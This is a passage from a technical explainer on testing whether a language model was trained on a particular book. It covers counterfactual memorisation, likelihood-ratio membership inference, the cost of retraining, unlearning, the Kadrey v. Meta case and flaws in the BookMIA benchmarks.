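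About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Researchers who measure memorisation by what a model outputs find that more copies mean more memorisation. The two results are compatible because a model is most likely to reproduce a passage that appeared a hundred times in its training data, but removing one of those copies changes almost nothing.

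Duplicate copies can seriously distort the result for a book. Suppose a company's collection contained fifty pirated copies of the novel. Counterfactual memorisation, calculated file by file, would be close to zero for each copy, even if the model could recite whole chapters. The calculation has to treat all fifty copies as one item, included in or left out of each subset together. This is again a choice of privacy unit, and the wrong choice would favour the company that had copied the book most often.

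Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how training on one text affects accuracy on another, which they call *counterfactual influence*. The formula is the same, but it scores the models on a different text x′. Two websites had run nearly the same Associated Press story about a book by Pope Benedict XVI. Training on one version raised accuracy on the other by 12 points, compared with 17 points on the version itself. For two differently worded reports of one ice hockey match, the influence was 7 points. For most pairs of texts, it was close to zero.

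A similar calculation could estimate how much training on a review that quotes a novel improves a model's performance on that novel. The strong influences that Zhang and colleagues found mostly came from shared wording. They suspected that larger models would also show influence between texts that share only their meaning, but their models were too small to test this.

Each model was trained for 60 *epochs*, or passes through its data, although accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five. Developers of large models often make only one pass. The scores therefore probably overstate how much of any one text a commercial model would memorise, but they are a good guide to which texts models memorise more than others.

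### The likelihood-ratio attack

Counterfactual memorisation describes a text and a way of training. The company's own model doesn't appear in the formula, so a score of 0.46 for the novel would show that models of this kind usually gain a lot from it, and nothing about whether this company used it. Carlini and colleagues' *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, uses the same two groups of models to reach a verdict on a third one:

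1. Train many reference models on random subsets of data like the company's, half of them with the text and half without.
2. Record each reference model's score on the text.
3. Fit a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the scores of the "with" models and another to those of the "without" models. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
4. Score the company's model on the text and find the height of each curve at that score.
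5. Divide the height of the "with" curve by the height of the "without" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio, Λ.
6. Answer "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the test flags only a set share of texts known to be non-members.

In symbols, if s is the score of the company's model,

Λ = N(s; μ_with, σ²_with) / N(s; μ_without, σ²_without)

where N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean μ and variance σ².

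The ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that catches the most members compares how probable the evidence is under the two hypotheses. Ideally the evidence would be the entire model, but nobody can calculate the probability that training produces a particular set of weights, so Carlini and colleagues used the model's score on the one text instead. Their test is therefore guaranteed to be the best only among tests based on that score, and only if the scores follow bell curves.

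Invented numbers for two passages, in nats per token, show the arithmetic.

| Passage | "With" models: mean (standard deviation) | "Without" models: mean (standard deviation) | Company's model | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen paragraph | −0.60 (0.15) | −3.00 (0.20) | −0.50 | about 10³⁴ |
| Ordinary page | −2.95 (0.10) | −3.00 (0.10) | −2.94 | 1.2 |

The result for the kitchen paragraph is conclusive, but the figure of 10³⁴ is not literal, because it depends on the shape of a bell curve more than twelve standard deviations from its centre, where no one has ever observed a score. The ordinary page is more typical. Its two curves overlap almost completely, so a ratio of 1.2 is almost no evidence. If another training run on the same data had given the page a score of −3.02, the ratio would have been 0.8 and would have favoured the opposite conclusion.

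Because each text has its own pair of curves, LiRA has the baseline that a simple likelihood threshold lacks.

An *offline* version of the test needs less computation because it uses only the "without" models. It calculates how often such a model would score at least as high as the company's. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, it identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full test.

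The offline version of LiRA comes close to supplying the false-positive rate that Zhang, Das and colleagues asked for in 2024, because its "without" models come from repeating the training without the work. These models have to be trained in a similar way to the company's, which an outsider still cannot verify, but they don't need to use the same documents. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the reference models' training sets shared no examples with the target's, as long as both came from the same kind of data.

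LiRA worked far better on images than on text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with 256 reference models, it identified 8.4% of the members in one standard image dataset and 27.6% in another. For a small GPT-2 model trained on half a million Wikipedia sentences, it identified 1.4% of the members. Flagging the sentences with the highest likelihood identified 0.1%, the same as guessing.

### Four thousand language models

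This left open whether LiRA would work on language models trained the way developers train them. Most researchers had either used tests without reference models, which often did no better than guessing, or tried strong tests on collections of fewer than 100,000 texts. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages from C4, using training sets of up to about 50 million pages. They trained each model on a random half of a larger pool, so each page was in the training set of about half the models.

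They first tested how many reference models to use, and found that more helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from 128 models trained with a given page to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. They settled on 128 in total, 64 trained with each page and 64 without it.

The main experiment used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and made a single pass through the data.

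| Model size (parameters) | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The test beat guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7, and its AUC did not rise or fall steadily with size. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million pages, the test consistently worked better on larger models. In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more data, which may have offset the effect of size.

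Repetition made far more difference. When a 44-million-parameter model saw half the pages twice, for the same total number of tokens, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 500,000 pages, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three, and after thirteen passes the test was nearly perfect. So LiRA can recognise a training page almost without error if the model has seen it often enough, but a model sees a novel very few times if it appears once in a very large collection.

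An AUC is a poor measure of whether a test can give the confident verdicts a claimant would need. For the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 pages with the highest LiRA scores were members. Since members and non-members were equally common in the pool, the true-positive rate (TPR) at that threshold was only about 2.5 times the FPR. Even differentially private training with an ε of only 0.9 would permit a test this successful. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any such limit, and a page chosen for its strangeness might be much easier to detect.

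The membership test picked out training pages that the model would essentially never reproduce. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the same 1,000 pages and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was 0.7%, and for most pages it was below 10⁻⁴³.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the data

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether retraining would change the verdict on a given page. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so pages, changing only the random seed that sets their order, and tested all 127 models against one set of 128 reference models. The overall AUC was 0.752 and varied by only about 0.007 between runs, but the verdicts on individual pages changed a great deal.

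Their measure is the *flip rate*, the chance that two of these runs give opposite verdicts on the same page. If a share θ of runs leads to the verdict "member", the flip rate is

flip = 2θ(1 − θ)

The measure of disagreement between runs is zero when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they split evenly. A page's verdict counted as no better than a coin flip if between 52 and 75 of the 127 runs flagged the page, since a fair coin could easily produce any count in that range.

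At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were coin flips by this standard, compared with 0.03% of non-members. Another fifth or so of members were nearly as unstable, with a flip rate of at least 0.4. At a stricter FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the members that the test correctly flagged in a given run were coin flips, and 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. These figures understate the role of chance, because a member that the test catches in only one run out of ten has a low flip rate, since the other nine runs give the same wrong answer.

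The order of the data matters partly because it determines when the model trains on each page. In a separate experiment with 140-million-parameter models, pages from the end of training were easier to identify than pages from the beginning, whose effect later training had partly overwritten. Reshuffling the data can move a page from one end of training to the other. Longer pages also tended to be easier to identify.

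A positive verdict on a coin-flip page is still some evidence that the company used the page, so Hayes and colleagues are a little too harsh in concluding that a correct verdict on such a page is a lucky draw and does not support a reliable claim. The verdicts are unstable almost entirely for members, so the main harm is that the test fails to confirm true claims. Membership was assigned at random, so coin-flip pages should make up about 18% of non-members, as they do of members. The test flags 2% of all non-members. Even if every one of those false alarms fell on a coin-flip page, the test would flag only about 11% of the coin-flip non-members, against about half of the coin-flip members. As a rough bound, a positive verdict on a coin-flip page is therefore at least four times as likely if the company used the page as if it did not.

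Still, 11% is much higher than 2%. A test's FPR is an average over many texts, and the risk of a false accusation could be several times higher than that average for one author's page. Zhang, Das and colleagues warned about this gap with an invented example, and these experiments suggest it could be large in practice.

Hayes and colleagues tested web pages one at a time, so they did not examine the advantage of testing a whole book. Their pages averaged about 400 tokens. A 100,000-token novel is as long as about 250 of them, and a company would normally include all of it or none in its training data. Weak evidence from 250 passages can add up to strong evidence if the errors on different passages are mostly independent. Passages by the same author on the same subject share some errors, which limits the benefit.

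### Getting by with fewer models

The need for 128 reference models is partly due to LiRA itself. Hayes and colleagues compared it with a rival test, RMIA, which divides the target model's score on a text by the reference models' average score and checks how that ratio ranks among the ratios for other texts. With four "with" models and four "without" models, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. LiRA did better once there were more than 16 of each.

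LiRA also loses information when it reduces a passage to one average score. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, kept a separate score for every token and modelled how the scores vary together. Suppose one training run happens to produce a model that is slightly worse at describing kitchens. It will score nearly every token of the kitchen paragraph a little lower. A test that treats the tokens as independent will count each lower score as separate evidence against membership, while a test that accounts for how the scores usually vary together can attribute them all to one chance difference between training runs.

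The relationships between tokens are hard to estimate because a passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 variances and covariances, and each reference model supplies only one example of how the tokens behave. Rossi and colleagues blended the measured covariances with a simpler pattern in which all tokens vary equally and independently, giving the simple pattern more weight when they had few models. They also assumed that the "with" and "without" models vary in the same way around their different averages, which doubles the number of examples.

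At an FPR of 0.01%, this uncovered up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as ordinary LiRA, and in some cases it needed only a tenth as many reference models. Even the largest gain meant catching only around 1% of members, because ordinary LiRA's rate was near 0.01%, hardly better than guessing. The language-model experiments either trained a small, older type of network from scratch or gave a finished model further training on a small collection, and neither is much like a single pass through a large part of the web.

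*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of models to two. It splits a collection randomly in half and trains one model on each half, as Vyas and colleagues did for near access-freeness, so that each model serves as the reference for the texts in the other half. A text's score, called its *target reference advantage*, is its gain between the two models.

If the split is random, this score is an unbiased estimate of the text's counterfactual memorisation, for subsets of half the collection and with log-probability as M. This is because one model is a random draw from the runs that include the text and the other is a random draw from the runs that do not. But the estimate is noisy because it comes from a single pair of models.

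The noise largely cancels when scores are averaged over many texts. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that the expected score of a random training text equals the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on its training text. The average log-probability of the training texts is minus the training loss under the model trained on them, and minus the test loss under the other model, which has not seen them. The two models had identical training on equivalent data, so their expected test losses are the same, and the difference between the averages equals the gap in expectation. Two models are therefore enough to measure how much a training procedure memorises overall.

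Comparing the pair also separates what a model has worked out from what it has stored. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to fill in a number for each of many fictional job applicants. A rule that the text never stated determined the number from details in the applicant's file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and stored almost nothing about individual applicants. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could fit the data only by tying each number to an applicant's name, and memorisation rose.

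The number of models needed to test one text depends on the size of the gain relative to the noise. Suppose that a passage's score varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The kitchen paragraph's gain of 2.5 is about 18 times as large, so one pair of models would be enough to detect it. One pair could not distinguish a gain of 0.05 from the noise, and reducing the uncertainty to half the size of that gain would take about 32 pairs, or 64 models. Even one additional training run is a major expense for a frontier model.

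## Leaving one novel out of a frontier model: the cost and the shortcuts

A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it released in July 2024, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the novel would make up about one part in 115 million of the data. Stanford University's AI Index team estimated in 2025 that training this model cost about $170 million, which makes the novel's share about $1.50. Training the model again without the novel, to see what difference it made, would cost the full $170 million.

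### What to leave out

Somebody first has to decide which documents count as the book. Cohen answers this with a graph that has a point for every work and an arrow from a work c to a work w whenever w *stems from* c in a way that matters for copyright. Every work stems from itself. The *scrub* operation then removes from a dataset D everything that stems from c:

scrub(D, c) = all works w in D with no arrow from c to w

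Cohen calls a model trained on the scrubbed data a clean-room model. The name comes from reverse engineering, where engineers work from a description of what a rival product does but never see the product, so any resemblance in their design must be their own work.

Scrubbing the novel removes every pirated copy, the screenplay, and the German translation, even though the translation shares almost no tokens with the original. It also removes a review that reproduces a page of the text. It leaves another author's independently written novel about a lighthouse keeper, and probably a web page that gives only the bare plot, since copyright doesn't protect ideas. A clean-room model can therefore still learn the novel's ideas if another author has expressed them in their own words.

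Removing both the copies of the novel and the reviews that quote it is the right way to test whether the model holds the novelist's expression, whatever the source. To test whether the company trained on a copy of her book, the comparison should remove the copies but keep the reviews, which would have been on the web in any case. Otherwise, a company that never had the book could show a large gain on the book's most quoted page.

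Cohen accepts that a developer would have to work with the actual graph, which nobody has. Software can find exact copies and most long excerpts in 15 trillion tokens. Finding a translation or an adaptation is harder, and deciding whether it stems from the novel is a legal judgement. Developers also train on text that earlier models wrote. If one of those models had memorised the kitchen paragraph, the paragraph could appear in a file with no visible connection to the book.

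### Ninety-nine training runs

Suppose the company did not use the novel, and someone trains N more models without it, using the same procedure and data and changing only the random seed. The company's model and the N new ones are then interchangeable, so each is equally likely to give the novel the highest score. If we accuse the company whenever its model gives the highest score, the chance of a false accusation is 1/(N + 1). Ranking alone cannot certify a lower false-positive rate (FPR).

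| FPR that the ranking can certify | Runs without the novel | Cost at $170 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $1.5 billion |
| 1% | 99 | $17 billion |
| 0.1% | 999 | $170 billion |

Fewer runs are enough if the scores follow a bell curve. To reach an FPR of 1%, the company's model would have to score about 4.1 standard deviations above the average of five runs, or about 8 above the average of three. The kitchen paragraph, at more than twelve, would exceed both thresholds, and using three runs would cut the cost to $510 million. But three scores are too few to show whether the distribution is a bell curve, and the ordinary pages of a novel will fall far below either threshold.

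The same runs could be used to test many authors' books if each run left out a random selection of books, as in the random-subset estimator. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 200,000 books and enough runs that each book is left out of 99 runs on average.

| Share of books each run leaves out | Runs needed | Total cost | Cost per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 198 | $34 billion | $170,000 |
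| 10% | 990 | $170 billion | $840,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | $1.7 trillion | $8.4 million |

The design that needs the fewest training runs also distorts the comparison most. Its reference models have trained on only half of the other books, so they are probably worse at predicting fiction than the company's model, which trained on all of them. The company's model would therefore probably give the novelist's book a higher score than the reference models do, even if it had never trained on hers. This makes a false accusation more likely. It also breaks the ranking argument, which requires the company's model to be interchangeable with the reference models. Leaving out fewer books per run reduces the distortion but requires proportionally more runs.

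### Predicting the effect without retraining

*Data attribution* methods try to predict how a model would have behaved with different training data. They give every training document a weight, which multiplies its effect on the model at each training step. A weight of 1 means normal training and a weight of 0 means leaving the document out. Let f(w) be the novel's average log-probability under a model trained with the weights w. The derivative of f with respect to a document's weight is its *influence*. It measures how quickly the score changes as the document counts for slightly more or slightly less. If a straight line is a good approximation, then

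gain from the novel ≈ the sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over all the documents i that belong to the novel

with each derivative taken at full weight.

For simple statistical models, a formula gives the influence. For neural networks, researchers had to approximate it, and their predictions matched real retraining poorly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated it exactly by saving enough information to work backwards through every step of the training run. To check the predictions, they repeatedly dropped a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses on test items with the actual ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma 2B, a small Google language model that they trained further on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

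The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every random choice in training because they wanted to predict how one specific model would have turned out, whereas the older methods predict the average over many possible runs. The novelist also asks about one specific model, but a prediction for a single run isn't enough to calculate an FPR. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging their predictions over many seeds would recover the average effect, though each additional seed requires another training run.

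Applying the method to one novel instead of random deletions raises three further problems. The method works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that a small change in a weight changes the result in a steady, predictable way. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Developers can often build a smooth version, but the company would have had to train its model that way.

The straight line may also fail to predict how removing a text affects the model's score on that same text. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test this case, only how random deletions affect other items. Suppose the kitchen paragraph scores −3.0 nats per token at weight 0, −1.0 at weight one half and −0.5 at full weight. On a smooth curve through those points, the slope at full weight is only about 0.5, so the method would predict a gain of 0.5 when the true gain is 2.5. This underestimate would favour the company, and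 would probably be worst for the most thoroughly memorised passages.

Finally, the method doesn't save an individual author any computation. Working backwards through training takes about as much computation as training itself, and has to be done separately for every score. One pass shows how every document in the collection affected the novel's score, but the novelist needs only the effect of her own book. Retraining once without it, with the same seed, would take about as much computation and give her the true answer.

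A successor, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), reduces the computation needed when there are many scores to explain. Because derivatives add up, one backward pass can measure the influences on a weighted mixture of many scores. The paper's two algorithms measure a limited number of mixtures and use the results to estimate the influences on each score. They beat the existing alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters trained on simple children's stories.

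This works best when the scores have a lot in common, and a book's effect on how the model handles that book's own wording is the part least likely to be shared. If a hundred novels had nothing in common, ten passes would recover on average only about a tenth of that effect for each novel. The method is therefore more promising for finding the sources of a model's general abilities than for testing a hundred separate memorisation claims.

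### Altering or reusing an existing model

*Machine unlearning* alters a finished model so that it behaves as if certain documents had not been in its training data. A typical method continues training briefly, lowering the probability of the unwanted text while trying to keep everything else the same. This takes very little computation compared with a new training run. If it worked, the company could remove the novel's influence from a copy of its model and use the result as the counterfactual model.

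Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the altered model with one retrained without the documents, which is practical at small scale. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, taught language models facts about them, and then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the methods they tested was effective. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most at least partly stopped the models from reproducing the text verbatim. Only one avoided serious leakage of membership, measured by whether a membership test gave similar results for the deleted text on the altered and retrained models.

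The leakage matters here because the novelist's comparison depends on the probability that the second model gives her text. Stopping recitation is easy, since it only requires lowering that probability far enough. But if the retrained model would have given the kitchen paragraph −3 nats per token and the altered model gives it −6, the measured gain is 5.5 when it should be 2.5. If the probability is not lowered enough, the measured gain is too small. An expert who can choose the method and its strength can therefore choose the measured gain, and only retraining would expose the error.

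Restarting from a saved checkpoint gives an exact answer for less money, if the developer kept complete records. The novel has no effect on the model until training first reaches it, so the developer could go back to the last checkpoint before that point and continue with the same seed and data order, minus the novel. For a single copy at a random position, this means repeating half the training run on average, at a cost of $85 million. With m copies scattered at random, the average share to repeat is m/(m + 1), which is 98% for fifty pirated copies.

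Restarting from a late checkpoint, regardless of where the copies are, would take much less compute, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from the earlier copies, so the comparison would tend to understate the book's effect. Another shortcut is to add the book to the last stretch of training and measure the gain. Hayes and colleagues found that pages from the end of training are easier to detect than pages from the beginning, so this experiment would probably exaggerate the effect of a copy that came early.

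If a model from before the novel was written already exists, it can serve as the model without the book, without any new training. Vyas and colleagues accepted a model trained only on material older than the work as a safe model. But the older and newer models differ in far more than one book. If the newer one predicts all fiction better by 0.1 nats per token, it will show a gain of 13,000 nats over the length of a novel that it never trained on. An older model is therefore useful only with a way of estimating that general improvement, and it can't be used for books published before its training data ended.

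### One book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta used the leave-one-out idea in its defence. In April 2025 *Vanity Fair* quoted one of Meta's expert witnesses as saying that a single book changed a model's performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise".

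Meta made the same argument when it asked the court for judgment without a trial. Its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes any individual book's contribution to model performance as "infinitesimally small and negligible", citing the declaration of an expert named Ungar. Meta argued that if one book is worth almost nothing as training data, negotiating hundreds of thousands of separate licences would cost more than the licences are worth, so no market for them could form.

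Training on a novel can greatly improve a model's predictions of the novel's text while barely changing its benchmark score, the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Suppose the novel raised the log-likelihood of its own text by an average of 0.05 nats per token, which is too little for one pair of runs to detect on a single passage. Over 130,000 tokens, the gain adds up to 6,500 nats, yet the models with and without the novel might answer every exam question identically. Conversely, a chemistry textbook could raise the score on science questions without the model memorising a single paragraph.

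A benchmark also cannot measure an effect this small. If the 0.06% means percentage points, it amounts to six questions on a test of 10,000, and a different random seed could easily change that many answers. The figure is therefore an upper limit set by noise, and it would have been about the same whether the book contributed nothing or a little.

Nick Vincent, who writes about the value of training data, argued in April 2025 that removing one item at a time is relevant to payment only if every author would bargain alone. If all the world's creators acted together, they could claim credit for 100% of the model's performance. He considers both extremes unrealistic and would rather measure the value of whole economic sectors, firms or interest groups. He also thinks technical arguments cannot settle the right group size, because it depends on how well creators can organise.

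In experiments, Meta replaced part of a model's training data with books from LibGen, a large pirate library, and retrained the model, which then performed notably better on benchmarks. A collection can be valuable even if removing any one book has no noticeable effect, because the model can learn nearly the same things from the others.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the training claim in Meta's favour in June 2025. He wrote in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that books make especially valuable training data, but he did not need to decide what one book was worth. He considered it irrelevant whether a market for licensing books as training data could form, because the authors had no legal right to such a market when the use was this "transformative".

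The judge thought the authors' most promising argument was that models trained on their books could flood the market with competing ones. To assess that harm, he said, a court should compare the actual world with one in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books. A model trained without any of those books would presumably be much worse at writing long texts, and a leave-one-out test on Silverman's memoir could not reveal that. The authors lost largely because they had offered no evidence about this comparison. The judge stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen people and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

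The evidence about memorisation came from attempts to extract text. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the Llama model most prone to reciting them. These results showed that nobody could use Llama as a substitute for reading the books. They gave weaker support to Meta's broader claim that none of any individual work's original expression remained in the model. Meta had given its models extra training to stop them from reciting such text, and a model can learn not to recite a page while its weights still hold much of the information. Comparing likelihoods before that training would have tested the claim more directly.

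A separate claim in the case, that Meta also distributed the books while downloading them over a file-sharing network, was still pending in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

### Paying by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed a royalty scheme that does not require choosing one group. For an output that a user has paid for, they value each combination of copyright owners' data by the log-probability of that output under a model trained on that combination.

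Suppose a model writes out the kitchen paragraph, which appears in the data of two owners, the novelist and the publisher of an anthology that reprints the page. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Owners whose data the model trained on | Log-probability of the paragraph |
|---|---|
| Neither | −150 nats |
| Novelist only | −25 nats |
| Anthology publisher only | −25 nats |
| Both | −20 nats |

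Together, the two owners' texts raised the log-probability by 130 nats. Leaving out the novelist's texts lowers it by only 5, because the anthology still contains the page, and leaving out the publisher's texts also lowers it by 5. Leave-one-out comparisons would therefore attribute only 10 of the 130 nats to the two owners.

The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint gain in economics, is the improvement each owner adds when the owners join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The novelist adds 125 nats if she joins first and 5 if she joins second, so her value is 65. The publisher's value is also 65, and the two add up to the full 130. Each owner's share of the royalty is their value divided by the total, so here they would split the payment equally. An owner whose data had no effect on the paragraph would get nothing.

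The scheme needs a model for every combination of owners, so two owners require four models and twenty require more than a million. Exact calculation is infeasible for commercial training, so any practical version would have to sample some of the combinations and replace full training with a method that takes less compute, such as further training of an existing model. Errors from whichever shortcut it used would then affect its results.

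It can also reward copying. If the novelist reposted the page under another name, three owners would have nearly the same text, and her two identities would collect two-thirds of the royalty. A pirate site hosting the novel could claim a share in the same way. To prevent this, somebody would first have to trace every copy back to her with a graph like Cohen's.

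## BookMIA: tests that use only the finished model

Almost no author can retrain the model, and most of the shortcuts are also unavailable because they require the company's training records. But an author can usually get the finished model, or at least its answers to prompts. Researchers call tests that need nothing else *reference-free*.

### Scores from one model

Someone using a reference-free test has only one column of the novelist's table, the one for the model with the novel. Four common scores try to make up for the missing column:

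- *Loss* is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed. A low loss counts as evidence of membership, whatever the text.
- *Compression-calibrated loss* divides the loss by the size of the text after zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, has shrunk it. Repetitive text shrinks a lot, so a low loss on it counts for less.
- *Min-K%* averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a training text contains fewer.
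- *Min-K%++* first rescales each token's log-probability by how predictable the text was at that point, and then averages the lowest results.

Suppose two ten-token passages both have an average log-probability of −1.6 nats per token. In the first, every token scores −1.6. In the second, eight tokens score −0.5 and two score −6, perhaps because they spell an unfamiliar surname. They have the same loss, but Min-K% with K at 20 gives −1.6 for the first and −6 for the second, which makes the second look much less like training data.

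For Min-K%++, *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the rescaled score of a token xₜ as

(log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that point. Suppose the next word of the text had a probability of 10%. If the model gave the other 90% to a single word, the score is about −3, since the text departed from a confident prediction. If the model spread the 90% evenly over ninety other words, the score is about +3, since no other word was as likely.

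None of these adjustments shows what the model would have done without the text. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made of common words, repeating the stock-phrase mistake. Min-K%++ needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 do not provide.

### Fifty memorised books and fifty new ones

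Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). To test it on books, they needed some that were in GPT-3's training data and some that were not, but OpenAI had not disclosed which books it had used. For members, they took 50 books that earlier research had found ChatGPT to have memorised. For non-members, they took 50 books first published in 2023, too late for GPT-3. They cut 100 random 512-word passages from each book, 10,000 in all. Later papers call this benchmark BookMIA, after "membership inference attack".

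| Score | AUC on GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.88 |
| Loss | 0.84 |
| Compression-calibrated loss | 0.81 |

Shi and colleagues then chose the threshold that classified these passages most accurately and applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of books in the Pile, a public training dataset. In nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged more than half of the passages. They took this as strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on books from Books3.

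The two groups of books differ in more than membership. The members are older, and ChatGPT could already recite them, so they are probably also more famous and more often quoted on the web. Any of these differences could lower a model's loss. The Books3 experiment had no control group of similar older books that were certainly not in GPT-3's training data. If Min-K% gives better scores to older, well-known prose, it would flag such books whether or not OpenAI had trained on them.

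### The same tests on a random split

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed these differences in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by using models with public training data. The makers of the Pile had set aside a random part of it as a test set, and the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the rest. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and years.

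The tests hardly worked. Across seven kinds of text, no test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, except on code from GitHub. On a sample of the whole Pile, with the largest model, loss reached 0.513, compression-calibrated loss 0.515 and Min-K% 0.521.

Duan and colleagues then kept the same models and tests, and again used Wikipedia text from before March 2020 as members, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model. The last row is for a test that subtracts the loss of another developer's model, which may itself have trained on the text.

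| Score | Non-members from the random split | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Compression-calibrated loss | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model's memory was the same in both columns. The newer articles mention people and events that were not in the model's training data, which makes the articles harder to predict. They also share less wording with that data. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the random-split articles appeared in the Pile, compared with 14% for the newer articles.

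The tests fail on the random split partly because the models were trained in a single pass. Duan and colleagues found that the tests improved steadily with more passes. The failure also comes partly from the tests, since Hayes and colleagues beat guessing on models trained in a single pass by using the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models.

Duan and colleagues also replaced one random token in each training passage with another random token and applied the loss test again, at a threshold that flagged 10% of non-members. It flagged none of the altered passages. Testing a different version of a book from the one used in training could therefore make a real member look like a non-member. The experiment exaggerates this problem, because a random token is much stranger than a misprint, but a pirated scan with errors may differ from the novelist's clean copy in many places.

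### Classifiers that never see the model

If old and new books differ enough, a classifier should be able to tell them apart without using a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried this on eight published benchmarks. For BookMIA, they counted how often each word appeared in each passage and trained a simple classifier on 80% of the passages to separate members from non-members. On the remaining 20%, it reached an AUC of 0.914 without access to GPT-3, compared with 0.88 for Min-K%.

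WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' benchmark of Wikipedia pages about events, was even easier. A rule that labelled a passage a member if it mentioned no date after 2022 identified 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. A classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack on a language model. These blind methods beat the best reported attack on all eight benchmarks.

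Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review). Their word-count classifier scored 0.937 on BookMIA, relying partly on "upon" and fragments of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn". Matching the books' publication dates was not enough to solve the problem. An earlier benchmark used books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Its members and non-members were originally published in similar years, between 1850 and 1910, but Gutenberg had released the non-members later. The classifier separated them almost perfectly by the standard notices at the start and end of each file. It still scored 0.889 after the first and last tenth of every book were removed, partly because the later releases contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

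Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks tested on benchmarks of this sort. They ran eleven attacks, old and new, on a random split of the Pile, excluding its GitHub code. The highest AUC was 0.539, and Min-K%++ scored between 0.491 and 0.529 depending on the kind of text. On the GitHub code, the word-count classifier reached 0.679 without using the language model, which probably explains the one apparent success in Duan and colleagues' results.

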